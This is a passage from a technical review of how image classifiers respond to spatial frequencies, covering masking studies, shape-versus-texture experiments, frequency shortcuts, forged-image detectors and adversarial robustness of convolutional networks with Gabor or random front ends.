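Gratings of a fixed strength can push a network well outside the range where its response is linear. For truly small changes, the Fourier transform of the gradient gives the sensitivity at all frequencies at once, as in Stamatescu and McDonnell's method. Krishnamachari and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With $\hat g$ for its transform, they summarised the sensitivity by ring,

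$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|\hat g(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|\hat g(u,v)|^2},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. They averaged the result over 1,000 validation images.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on house numbers to low ones. Networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. The popular convolutional networks trained on ImageNet resembled each other, but architecture had some influence. For example, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer to middle and high ones.

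The formula adds up all the frequencies in a ring, and outer rings contain more of them. A gradient with equal power at every frequency would therefore give a curve that rises steadily up to the Nyquist limit along the axes. This exaggerates the sensitivity to high frequencies, which makes the low-frequency result for house numbers stronger evidence. Krishnamachari and colleagues also added noise at single frequencies, a test that ring size does not affect. Errors peaked at middle to high frequencies for CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies for house numbers, so ring size does not explain the difference between the datasets.

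Lin and colleagues tracked the gradient's frequency spectrum during training. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the peak moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 epochs and stayed there for the remaining 180. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 epochs. The shift is consistent with simpler networks learning strong components before weak ones, but the experiment alone does not show whether the network learned low frequencies first because they are strong or because they are informative.

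To distinguish between these explanations, Lin and colleagues raised the power of high frequencies in CIFAR-10 by convolving the images with specially fitted kernels. They made one dataset with the same kernels for every class and another with different kernels for each class, so that the added detail in the second revealed the label. In both cases, the gradient's spectrum resembled the images' spectrum during the first three epochs. Power therefore seems to determine which frequencies a network responds to early in training.

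After training, accuracy from frequencies above 12 cycles per image alone was 68.2 percent with class-specific kernels and 15.5 percent with shared ones, compared with 27.2 percent for unaltered images. Strong high frequencies unrelated to the class made the network worse at using that band. The class-specific kernels add an artificial cue that is also present in the test images, so the experiment shows that a network will use such a cue when it is available. It does not measure how much class information ordinary photographs contain at those frequencies.

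### Critical-band masking

People recognise objects well despite noise at many frequencies, and vision scientists have long used this to find out which frequencies people need. The method, critical-band masking, comes from hearing research. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied it to 14 people and 76 trained networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

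The researchers took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, boat and clock, converted them to greyscale and reduced their contrast to a fifth of the original. To each photograph they added random noise filtered to a band one octave wide. The seven bands were centred between 1.75 and 112 cycles per image, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. People had unlimited time to choose one of the 16 categories for each photograph.

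For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise level at which accuracy dropped to 50 percent. A low threshold means a little noise in that band disrupts recognition. They converted the thresholds to a scale that rises by one each time the threshold halves, from 0 for thresholds above 0.16 to 4 for a threshold of 0.02. They then fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven values and measured its width at half height.

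The frequency band that people relied on was 1.00 octave wide, with the greatest sensitivity around 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found similar widths for letters and gratings. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves wide for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies above and below the human band therefore disrupted the networks but not people.

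The difference is large and holds for all 76 networks, but the exact widths are somewhat uncertain. The bands are an octave apart, so a curve one octave wide exceeds half its height in at most two of them. The human estimate is close to the narrowest width the design can resolve.

The width also depends on overall sensitivity to noise. Suppose one observer scores 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 across the seven bands, and another, who fails at half the noise level in every band, scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives widths of 2 and 3 octaves, although both observers have the same relative preference for the middle. Networks that had never seen low-contrast, noisy photographs may be more sensitive to noise at all frequencies, which would widen their curves.

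Masking shows the effect of large changes within a frequency band. It does not show that people need only one octave of the photograph. Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies from images and masking them with noise give different results in people, and they leave the comparison to later work.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has repeated these tests on larger models and on convolutional networks trained in new ways. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (May 2026) estimated the sensitivity of ImageNet networks from the spectra of adversarial perturbations, which concentrate on the frequencies where a limited change does most damage. In all their networks, the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. They also summed power over rings of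 frequencies, and the octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image contains three quarters of the frequencies up to 112, so the rise is partly due to the larger number of frequencies in the outer rings.

Many current models, including OpenAI's CLIP family, learn to match images with text. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested CLIP models by gradually replacing one frequency band of an image with the same band from an image of a different class. They measured how much the class score varied per unit of change in the pixels. The low band covered the bottom quarter of the frequency range and the high band the top fifth.

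After fine-tuning, a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 was more sensitive to the low band (3.28) than to the high band (2.06), while one built on ResNet-101 was more sensitive to the high band (7.45) than to the low band (4.24). A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, had sensitivities of 2.64 to the low band and 0.83 to the high band. Two CLIP models can therefore differ in which band affects them more, even when both use convolutional networks from the same family.

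Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, studied which frequencies make a model's mistakes differ from people's. They used a large CLIP-style transformer and a benchmark of distorted images that people had seen for 200 milliseconds. Error consistency measures whether the model and a person fail on the same images, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Blurring the model's input images raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37. A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=2.5$ pixels gave the best result.

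By the formula for a Gaussian's frequency response, this blur halves the contrast at about 17 cycles per image and leaves 15 percent at 28 cycles and almost nothing at 56. It therefore removes most of the band where people were most sensitive in the masking study. Viewing time may explain much of the discrepancy. People in that study could look for as long as they wanted, but Wolff and colleagues point out that brief presentation shifts human contrast sensitivity towards low frequencies. Their blur fits the sensitivity curve for short exposures fairly well. Blurring may also help by bringing the model's accuracy closer to human accuracy, since high error consistency requires the two to be similar.

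Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, differ in how sensitive they are to each frequency. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared such models with the human contrast sensitivity curve, which peaks at middle frequencies. Some models had a similar peak, and others had flat or steadily changing curves. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

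Hybrid images test what a model does when two frequency bands show different objects. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (November 2026) combined the low frequencies of one object's photograph with the remaining frequencies of another's, and asked people and models to pick the best description from 16 options. They then told the models which band to attend to. The table gives the low-frequency object's share of the answers that named either object.

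| Observer | Neutral question (%) | Told to use low frequencies (%) | Told to use high frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5 | – | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4 | 67.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 63.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1 | 56.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.1 | 57.1 | 34.7 |

People mostly named the coarse object, while the models split their answers much more evenly and differed in which way they leaned. Instructions shifted the models' balance by 7 to 15 points. They followed instructions about the left or right half of a picture almost perfectly, so a general failure to understand the task cannot explain the size of that shift.

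These percentages depend on the cutoff frequency between the two images. Gavrikov and colleagues set it at 15 percent of the maximum frequency along each axis, or about 34 cycles across a 448-pixel image. With a lower cutoff, more of the picture's content would come from the object shown in high frequencies. People's answers also depend on how large the image appears, because high frequencies are harder to see from farther away, whereas a model receives the same pixels every time.

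## Texture, shortcuts and small perturbations

A hybrid image combines the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. A well-known test from 2018 contrasts shape with texture, which only partly correspond to low and high frequencies. Researchers have also used frequency to explain why classifiers learn shortcuts and why imperceptible perturbations can change their answers. Frequency explains part of the behaviour in each case, but less than the early studies suggested.

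### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, and started only from pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. Ten people and the four networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

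When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The figure was 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. These percentages exclude the substantial fraction of answers that matched neither.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

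Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested a variant of ResNet-50 in which each unit receives input from at most 9×9 pixels of the image. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for the standard network. When they trained and tested both networks on stylised images, the variant's score was 10.0 percent and the standard network's was 79.0 percent.

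### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to this experiment. The textures also contained colour and pieces of outline; for man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. Style transfer also applied the texture to the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More generally, the cue a classifier follows when shape and texture conflict may be the more conspicuous one rather than the one it needs in ordinary photographs.

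Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the patches, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels but gives little weight to those of a very different colour, so it smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

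| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

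Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training considerably reduced the reliance on local shape. In the same tests, however, networks for aerial and satellite photographs depended heavily on texture, and those for medical images often depended on colour.

The ranking of shape above texture is uncertain because the treatments removed more shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. The larger loss of accuracy after the shuffle may therefore reflect the stronger treatment rather than a greater reliance on shape.

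Comparing networks and people on images altered in the same way avoids this problem. Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 percent and people's by about 2 percent. The network therefore depends on texture more than people do, which agrees with the older study, but it also depends more on local shape. "Biased towards texture" describes only the network's choices when texture and shape conflict.

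### Coarse textures and sharp outlines

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same at every position, which does not depend on frequency. If a zebra's flank fills a 224-pixel image and its stripes repeat every 32 pixels, the texture has 7 cycles per image, well below the 28 to 56 cycles at which people were most sensitive in the masking study. Enlarging a photograph lowers the frequency of every texture in it, but an enlarged brick wall is still a texture.

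Outlines need high frequencies to be sharp. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images coped better than the ordinary one with almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and reduced contrast. The exception was blur, which harmed it more. They suggest that the paintings had added many high frequencies to the training images and that the network relied on sharp edges. In this case, the network with the stronger preference for shape also depended more on fine detail.

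The suppression experiment partly equates texture with high frequency, because one of its two measures of texture is high-frequency energy. The bilateral filter removes faint detail more readily than bold patterns, so a zebra's stripes would largely survive it even though they are a texture.

Filters explain why texture is easy for a convolutional network to measure. A bandpass kernel, followed by ReLU and an average over the image, measures the strength of a frequency band wherever its patterns lie. Shuffling large patches hardly changes such averages, apart from the effect of the new borders between patches. If ResNet-50 used only these averages, the 6×6 shuffle should have reduced its accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell by almost three quarters. Unless the borders caused most of this loss, the network also uses how features are arranged over distances longer than a 37-pixel patch.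 Its filters do not determine how much weight it gives to that arrangement, since retraining on stylised images changed the preference without changing the architecture.

### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise one class. Unlike shortcuts in general, it does not necessarily fail when conditions change.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) first looked for such shortcuts in synthetic images. In each of four datasets, one of the four classes contained frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in every dataset, even when the band was the highest. This fits the planted-cue experiments of Caro and colleagues, in which networks with small shared kernels picked up class-specific patterns at high frequencies.

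For photographs, they used ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then filtered the test images of all ten classes, keeping only the 5 percent of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most. If the network still recognised the original class and also assigned many images from other classes to it, they counted that set of frequencies as a shortcut.

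| Network | Class | Its own filtered images recognised (%) | Other filtered images assigned to it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54 | 19 |
| ResNet-18 | Wagon | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 70 | 42 |
| ResNet-18 with stylised images | Siamese cat | 98 | 55 |

The zebra photographs had more energy at middle and high frequencies than those of other classes, and the network learned to recognise zebras early in training. The shortcut for the Siamese cat appeared when training with stylised images made texture unreliable. Wang and colleagues attribute this shortcut to shape, so frequency shortcuts are not always textures.

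The last column suggests that the filter itself pushes the network toward the Siamese cat class, because the network assigned more than half of the other filtered images to that class. Keeping a fixed set of frequencies amounts to convolving every image with the same kernel, which leaves the same few waves in all of them. The 98 percent therefore overstates how well those frequencies identify cats. The zebra result is more convincing because its two percentages are much further apart.

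To test the consequences, Wang and colleagues collected paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of related classes, using horses in place of zebras. ResNet-18 classified 3 percent of the horses as zebras, compared with an average success rate of 37 percent over the ten classes. They take this as evidence that the stripes had kept the network from learning the animal's shape. But the network had no class for horses, and "ox" is not clearly a worse label for a horse than "zebra". They also report that the network confidently classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra. This is more direct evidence that it relied on stripes, though it is a single example.

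### Shortcuts across a thousand classes

Removing frequencies one at a time would take an estimated 8,500 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) reduced this to 220 hours with a hierarchical search. The search divides the frequency plane into large squares, draws many random sets that each contain 60 percent of them, and keeps the sets that give the lowest loss for a class. It then repeats the draw within those sets, using smaller squares. After six rounds, just under 5 percent of the frequencies remain ($0.6^6$).

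Because the search evaluates frequencies together, it finds sets that the 2023 method missed. In the ten-class dataset, ResNet-18 recognised 90 percent of the oxen using the frequencies from this search, compared with 2 percent using those from the 2023 method.

Wang and colleagues compared classes with and without a shortcut on the full dataset, in two ResNets and two transformers. The shortcut classes generally had higher accuracy on ordinary test photographs, on newly collected ones, and on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. On sketches the difference nearly disappeared, and on cartoons, paintings and toys the shortcut classes did worse. They explain that most shortcuts correspond to textures, which remain in the corrupted photographs but are lost when the medium changes.

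A tendency to learn shortcuts did not make a network fragile in general. CCT, a compact transformer, had the most shortcut classes. Its accuracy was close to ResNet-50's on ordinary ImageNet photographs (80.6 percent against 80.1) and higher on the corrupted photographs (57.7 percent against 48.9). These comparisons are between existing classes and networks, so other differences could contribute. For example, classes with distinctive textures may be easier to recognise in photographs and harder to recognise in drawings for reasons unrelated to how a network learned them.

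The 2025 study also counts a class as having a shortcut without checking how many images of other things the filter pushes into that class. Since the search looks for the set of frequencies that best produces one label, it could find a set that makes almost any photograph resemble that class. This may have happened with "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of ordinary photographs of window screens but 94 percent of the filtered ones. The researchers infer that the network relied on simple features and failed to learn others. But any photograph reduced to a few isolated frequencies also looks like a regular mesh.

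A few frequencies can identify a class because convolution keeps frequencies separate until the first ReLU, so a class with an unusual power spectrum stands out in the average strength of the bands. The network need not contain a filter for exactly those frequencies. Its small kernels pass broad bands, and when Wang and colleagues repeated their search for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", they found shortcut sets with stripes at different orientations. Each set is therefore only one of several that are sufficient to identify the class.

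### Detectors of forged images

Shortcuts matter in practice when a classifier separates real photographs from computer-generated ones. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four convolutional networks to distinguish photographs of faces from faces made by ProGAN, an image generator from 2017. The detectors were accurate on new ProGAN images but did poorly on images from StyleGAN, a later generator trained on the same photographs.

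Each generator's average spectrum differed from that of real photographs in its own way, and the gap generally widened towards high frequencies, which may explain this result. StyleGAN's spectrum had a visible checkerboard pattern.

Upsampling is a likely source of such traces. Generators commonly build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid, which reverses what a stride does. Suppose a generator doubles the length of a row by copying each value into two neighbouring pixels. A grating with a period of 4 values then has a period of 8 pixels, but the copying turns its smooth curve into steps. The steps add a second grating at 3/8 of a cycle per pixel, with 41 percent of the amplitude of the first. Later kernels can weaken this second grating, but the kernels differ between generators, so the pattern that remains would differ too.

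Liu and colleagues then trained and tested the detectors on low-pass images. Accuracy on ProGAN images fell, but two of the four networks, ResNet18 and Xception, became substantially more accurate on StyleGAN images and on compressed or noisy forgeries. These two detectors had evidently depended on high frequencies specific to ProGAN images.

In a further experiment, a small detector's accuracy on StyleGAN and on altered images improved for about six epochs of training and then declined. Liu and colleagues link the decline to the frequency principle, that networks learn high frequencies last. But that principle concerns how rapidly the learned function varies with its input, not the spatial frequencies in an image. Overfitting of any kind would also produce the same curve, so the low-pass experiment is better evidence.

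The filter account fits this case closely, because the difference between the classes is largely spectral and the detectors' kernels can pass it. Using the account to predict whether a detector will transfer to a new generator requires knowing that generator's spectrum. ProGAN and StyleGAN are also old, so these results do not show how well detectors handle images from current generators.

### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

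To make an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ for an image $X$, an attacker looks for the small change that raises the network's loss $\ell$ the most:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(X+\delta).$$

When $\epsilon$ is very small, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by approximately the sum of $g\,\delta$ over the pixels, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If $\epsilon$ limits the $L_2$ norm of $\delta$, the perturbation that increases the loss most is $\epsilon g/\|g\|$. Its spectrum is the same as the gradient's up to a scale factor, so it directly shows how sensitive the network is to each frequency.

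Many attacks instead limit the change to each pixel. The best small perturbation is then $\epsilon$ times the sign of $g$. Taking the sign is nonlinear, so it can add frequencies absent from the gradient. If the gradient were a sinusoidal grating, the perturbation would be a square wave, with 19 percent of its energy in added harmonics. Studies that use such attacks can therefore overstate the share of high frequencies in the gradient.

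Several early studies concluded that adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the high frequencies. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), the reasoning is that people are more sensitive to changes at low frequencies, while networks use both low and high frequencies, so an attacker can hide a change at high frequencies. The survey also cites a finding that universal perturbations, single patterns that work on many images, have most of their energy at high frequencies. Defences that blurred or compressed the image had some early success, which seemed to confirm the idea.

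Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that most of this evidence came from CIFAR-10. For each of three datasets, they averaged the spectrum of the network's gradient under attack over the test images. For a normally trained ResNet-18, the gradient was concentrated at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. They found the same pattern with VGG-16, with a limit on the perturbation's sum of squares, and with resized photographs, so neither the architecture nor the number of pixels explains it.

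They also confined attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high frequencies were the most effective against a normal network, and low frequencies were the most effective against a network trained on adversarial examples. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training made the networks more robust across the spectrum, without the reversal seen on CIFAR-10. The claim that such training shifts a network from high frequencies to low ones therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than larger photographs.

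A training experiment by Maiya and colleagues suggests why the datasets differ. They trained networks on images missing 90 percent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the range. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about 2 percent for CIFAR-10, 10 percent for TinyImageNet and 35 percent for ImageNet. The networks relied most on low frequencies for the datasets where they were also most vulnerable at those frequencies.

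### Dataset, network and robustness

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), but they found that perturbations for CIFAR-10 were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, not concentrated at the high end. They used a different network and attack, so the disagreement shows that the dataset is not the only influence. When they trained a network on low-pass CIFAR-10 images, its perturbations moved to low frequencies.

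*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the spectrum to both the dataset and the network's frequency bias. In that study, CIFAR-10 networks were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly at low ones.

Shao and colleagues found a rise towards high frequencies in ImageNet networks, partly because they added up power over rings, whereas Maiya and colleagues looked at each frequency separately. This difference partly explains why the rise seems to contradict the results above.

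If high frequencies cause adversarial vulnerability, making a network rely on low ones should remove it, but it did not in tests by Bernhard and colleagues. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's output for an image differed from its output for a low-pass version, then attacked the networks with changes of up to 3 percent of the brightness range per pixel. On house numbers, accuracy under attack was 41 percent at the best cutoff and zero at a looser one. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was zero at every cutoff.

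Bernhard and colleagues relate the difference to the data. The useful information in house-number images lies mostly at low frequencies, and an ordinary network trained on them is already insensitive to high frequencies. In the other two datasets, the useful information is spread over the spectrum. A penalty that also covered a high-pass version of each image worked better on those datasets, giving up to 12 percent on CIFAR-10 and 36 percent on the ImageNet subset.

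The most that a small perturbation can change a linear classifier's score depends on the size of the weights, not on their frequencies. If the weights are $w$, a perturbation of norm $\epsilon$ can change the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|$. The Fourier transform preserves the sum of squares, so moving all the energy of $w$ from high frequencies to low ones leaves this limit unchanged. Low frequencies help only indirectly, because photographs vary more there and smaller weights can therefore separate the classes by the same margin. A filter's frequency response can thus be used to predict which frequencies an attack will concentrate on, but not whether a small attack will succeed.

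Shao and colleagues found the same separation in deep networks. They began with networks trained both to classify images and to match recordings of human brain activity, which makes them more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with sensitivity to the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.98) and with sensitivity below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

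To test whether the change in frequency sensitivity caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain data. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside a chosen band, so that only this band still showed the object. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band. Steering them towards 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust. Steering them towards low frequencies helped only modestly, although it shifted their sensitivity far more than the brain data had. The researchers suspect that the benefit of brain data comes from how the network arranges object categories in its internal representation, and that the change in frequency sensitivity is a by-product.

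## What happens when the filters or the training images are changed

In trained networks, frequency sensitivity and robustness often vary together, but many other properties vary with them. Researchers have therefore tried to change directly which frequencies a network responds to. They have used fixed, hand-designed filters in the first layer, left kernels at their random starting values, replaced convolution with attention, and trained networks to favour chosen bands. Each of these changes also alters something besides frequency, which limits what researchers can conclude from it.

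### A bank of Gabor filters as the first layer

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 ImageNet networks and found that networks better at predicting recordings from neurons in macaque V1 were also more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85). They then built VOneNet, which replaces a classifier's first block with a fixed model of V1.

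The model has 512 channels of Gabor filters that stay fixed during training. Their orientations, frequencies and sizes follow distributions measured in the cortex. Half the channels imitate simple cells by applying ReLU, and the rest imitate complex cells by combining a sine filter with a cosine filter, so the response does not depend on phase. Each unit then receives random noise with a variance equal to its activation, as in real neurons. A learned 1×1 convolution passes the result to an ordinary network.

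Dapello and colleagues also trained versions with one component missing. They divided the filters at 2 cycles per degree, which is 16 cycles per image at the field of view they assumed. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The values for the altered versions are calculated from the reported differences.

| ResNet-50 version | Attacked images | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | Ordinary images |
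|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| VOneNet without noise | 20.5 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
| VOneNet without high-frequency filters | 47.3 | 41.9 | 67.0 |
| VOneNet without low-frequency filters | 49.5 | 39.3 | 71.8 |
| VOneNet without complex cells | 46.6 | 40.6 | 72.5 |
| VOneNet without simple cells | 49.1 | 35.2 | 69.6 |

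Removing the high-frequency filters had a modest effect. The network was more accurate on damaged images, especially noisy and blurred ones, but slightly less accurate under adversarial attack. The drop under attack suggests that high frequencies are not the main source of adversarial vulnerability.

Removing the noise had a far larger effect, eliminating nearly nine tenths of VOneNet's advantage over the standard network on attacked images. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of a standard ResNet-50, they obtained less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacked and damaged images. The filters therefore contribute mainly in combination with noise. This comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency, because VOneNet also has complex cells, weights that stay fixed during training, and more first-layer channels.

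The exact mixture of frequencies seems less important. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions instead of the measured ones left accuracy under attack about the same and lowered accuracy on damaged images by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), which adapts VOneNet to 64-pixel images, argues that matching V1 matters more than this result suggests.

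### Stronger attacks on the Gabor front end

The attacks on VOneNet were weak, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) tested the same front end, followed by a small three-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, which is common for that dataset.

Su and Kempe compared a model whose bandpass filters were fitted to neurons with a scattering transform, whose filters are also bandpass but were not fitted this way. A scattering transform filters the image with wavelets (localised waves at several scales), takes the magnitudes and averages them. They used two adversarial attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image along the gradient within a permitted limit, and AutoAttack, a benchmark suite of several attacks.

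| Front end | Noise | Ordinary images (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gabor filters | As in neurons | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.15 | 50.8 | 24.0 | 41.4 |
| None, adversarial training | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Without noise, neither the Gabor filters nor the wavelets, both bandpass, protected the network against adversarial attacks. With noise, the Gabor network was no more accurate than guessing under the PGD attack, though a standard network scored zero. The wavelet network did better under attack, but the noise lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 26 percentage points.

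The last column probably overstates the robustness of the noisy networks. AutoAttack should be at least as effective as PGD, and it was against the adversarially trained network. It was less effective than PGD against the noisy networks, which suggests that their randomness interfered with the attack, so the PGD figures are the safer upper limits on their robustness.

Two papers report greater robustness with other fixed front ends. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) removes the noise from VOneNet's Gabor stage and adds a model of the visual pathway before the cortex. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) puts a fixed filter, modelled on electrical connections between retinal cells, in front of several standard networks. But as Shao and colleagues point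 out about low-pass front ends, a fixed layer also changes the gradients that guide training and attacks. An attack may then fail because its gradient has become less useful, even if the classifier relies on the same features as before.

### Gabor filters and unfamiliar viewing distances

Morita and Okuno tested whether Gabor filters help a network generalise from few viewing conditions. They photographed ten objects on a turntable from four distances and five heights, 8,400 images in all. They trained each network on one distance and tested it on the other three. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four training distances.

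| Input | ResNet18 (%) | MobileNetV2 (%) | AlexNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 92.1 | 87.4 | 61.9 |
| Gabor filters, one scale and phase | 88.2 | 86.4 | 66.0 |
| Gabor filters, one scale and two phases | 91.1 | 87.6 | 66.3 |
| Gabor filters, two scales and two phases | 94.4 | 88.9 | 68.6 |

Changing the camera distance rescales the image and so shifts all its frequencies. The shift between the nearest and farthest camera positions is about 0.65 octaves, assuming that an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. Two filter scales half an octave apart cover this shift better than one, which may explain why the last row is the best for every network. The single-scale filters did particularly badly when ResNet18 was trained on the nearest images, lowering its accuracy from 90.9 to 80.1 percent.

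The filters also turn one greyscale channel into many and separate positive from negative responses before the image reaches the network. This gives a shallow network extra processing, and AlexNet, the shallowest of the three, gained the most. In ResNet18, a linear classifier attached to successive blocks was most accurate at an earlier block when the input was filtered. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the added depth and channels. A comparison with a bank of random filters of the same size could have tested this. The experiment did not include adversarial attacks.

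### Frozen random kernels

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, left every spatial kernel at its random starting values and trained only the rest of the network, including any 1×1 convolutions. Freezing the kernels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 percentage points in ResNet-50 and similar designs, but by at least 16 points in ResNet-18 and other designs without 1×1 convolutions after the spatial ones.

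A 1×1 convolution can build new kernels from random ones. If $R_{m,c}$ is the random kernel that connects input channel $c$ to intermediate unit $m$, and $p_{o,m}$ is a learned weight, then output $o$ applies the kernel

$$K_{o,c}=\sum_m p_{o,m}R_{m,c},$$

provided that nothing nonlinear comes between the two steps. The frequency responses add up in the same way. A random kernel has, on average, equal energy at all frequencies, but a weighted sum of random kernels can be a blur, a Laplacian or a first derivative.

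Gavrikov and Keuper tested this by inserting a learned 1×1 convolution directly after each spatial one in an 18-layer ResNet. They then increased the number of intermediate units per output channel. These are the ImageNet accuracies:

| Intermediate units per output channel | Random kernels, frozen (%) | Learned kernels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added mixing | 37.9 | 72.6 |
| 1 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
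| 64 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

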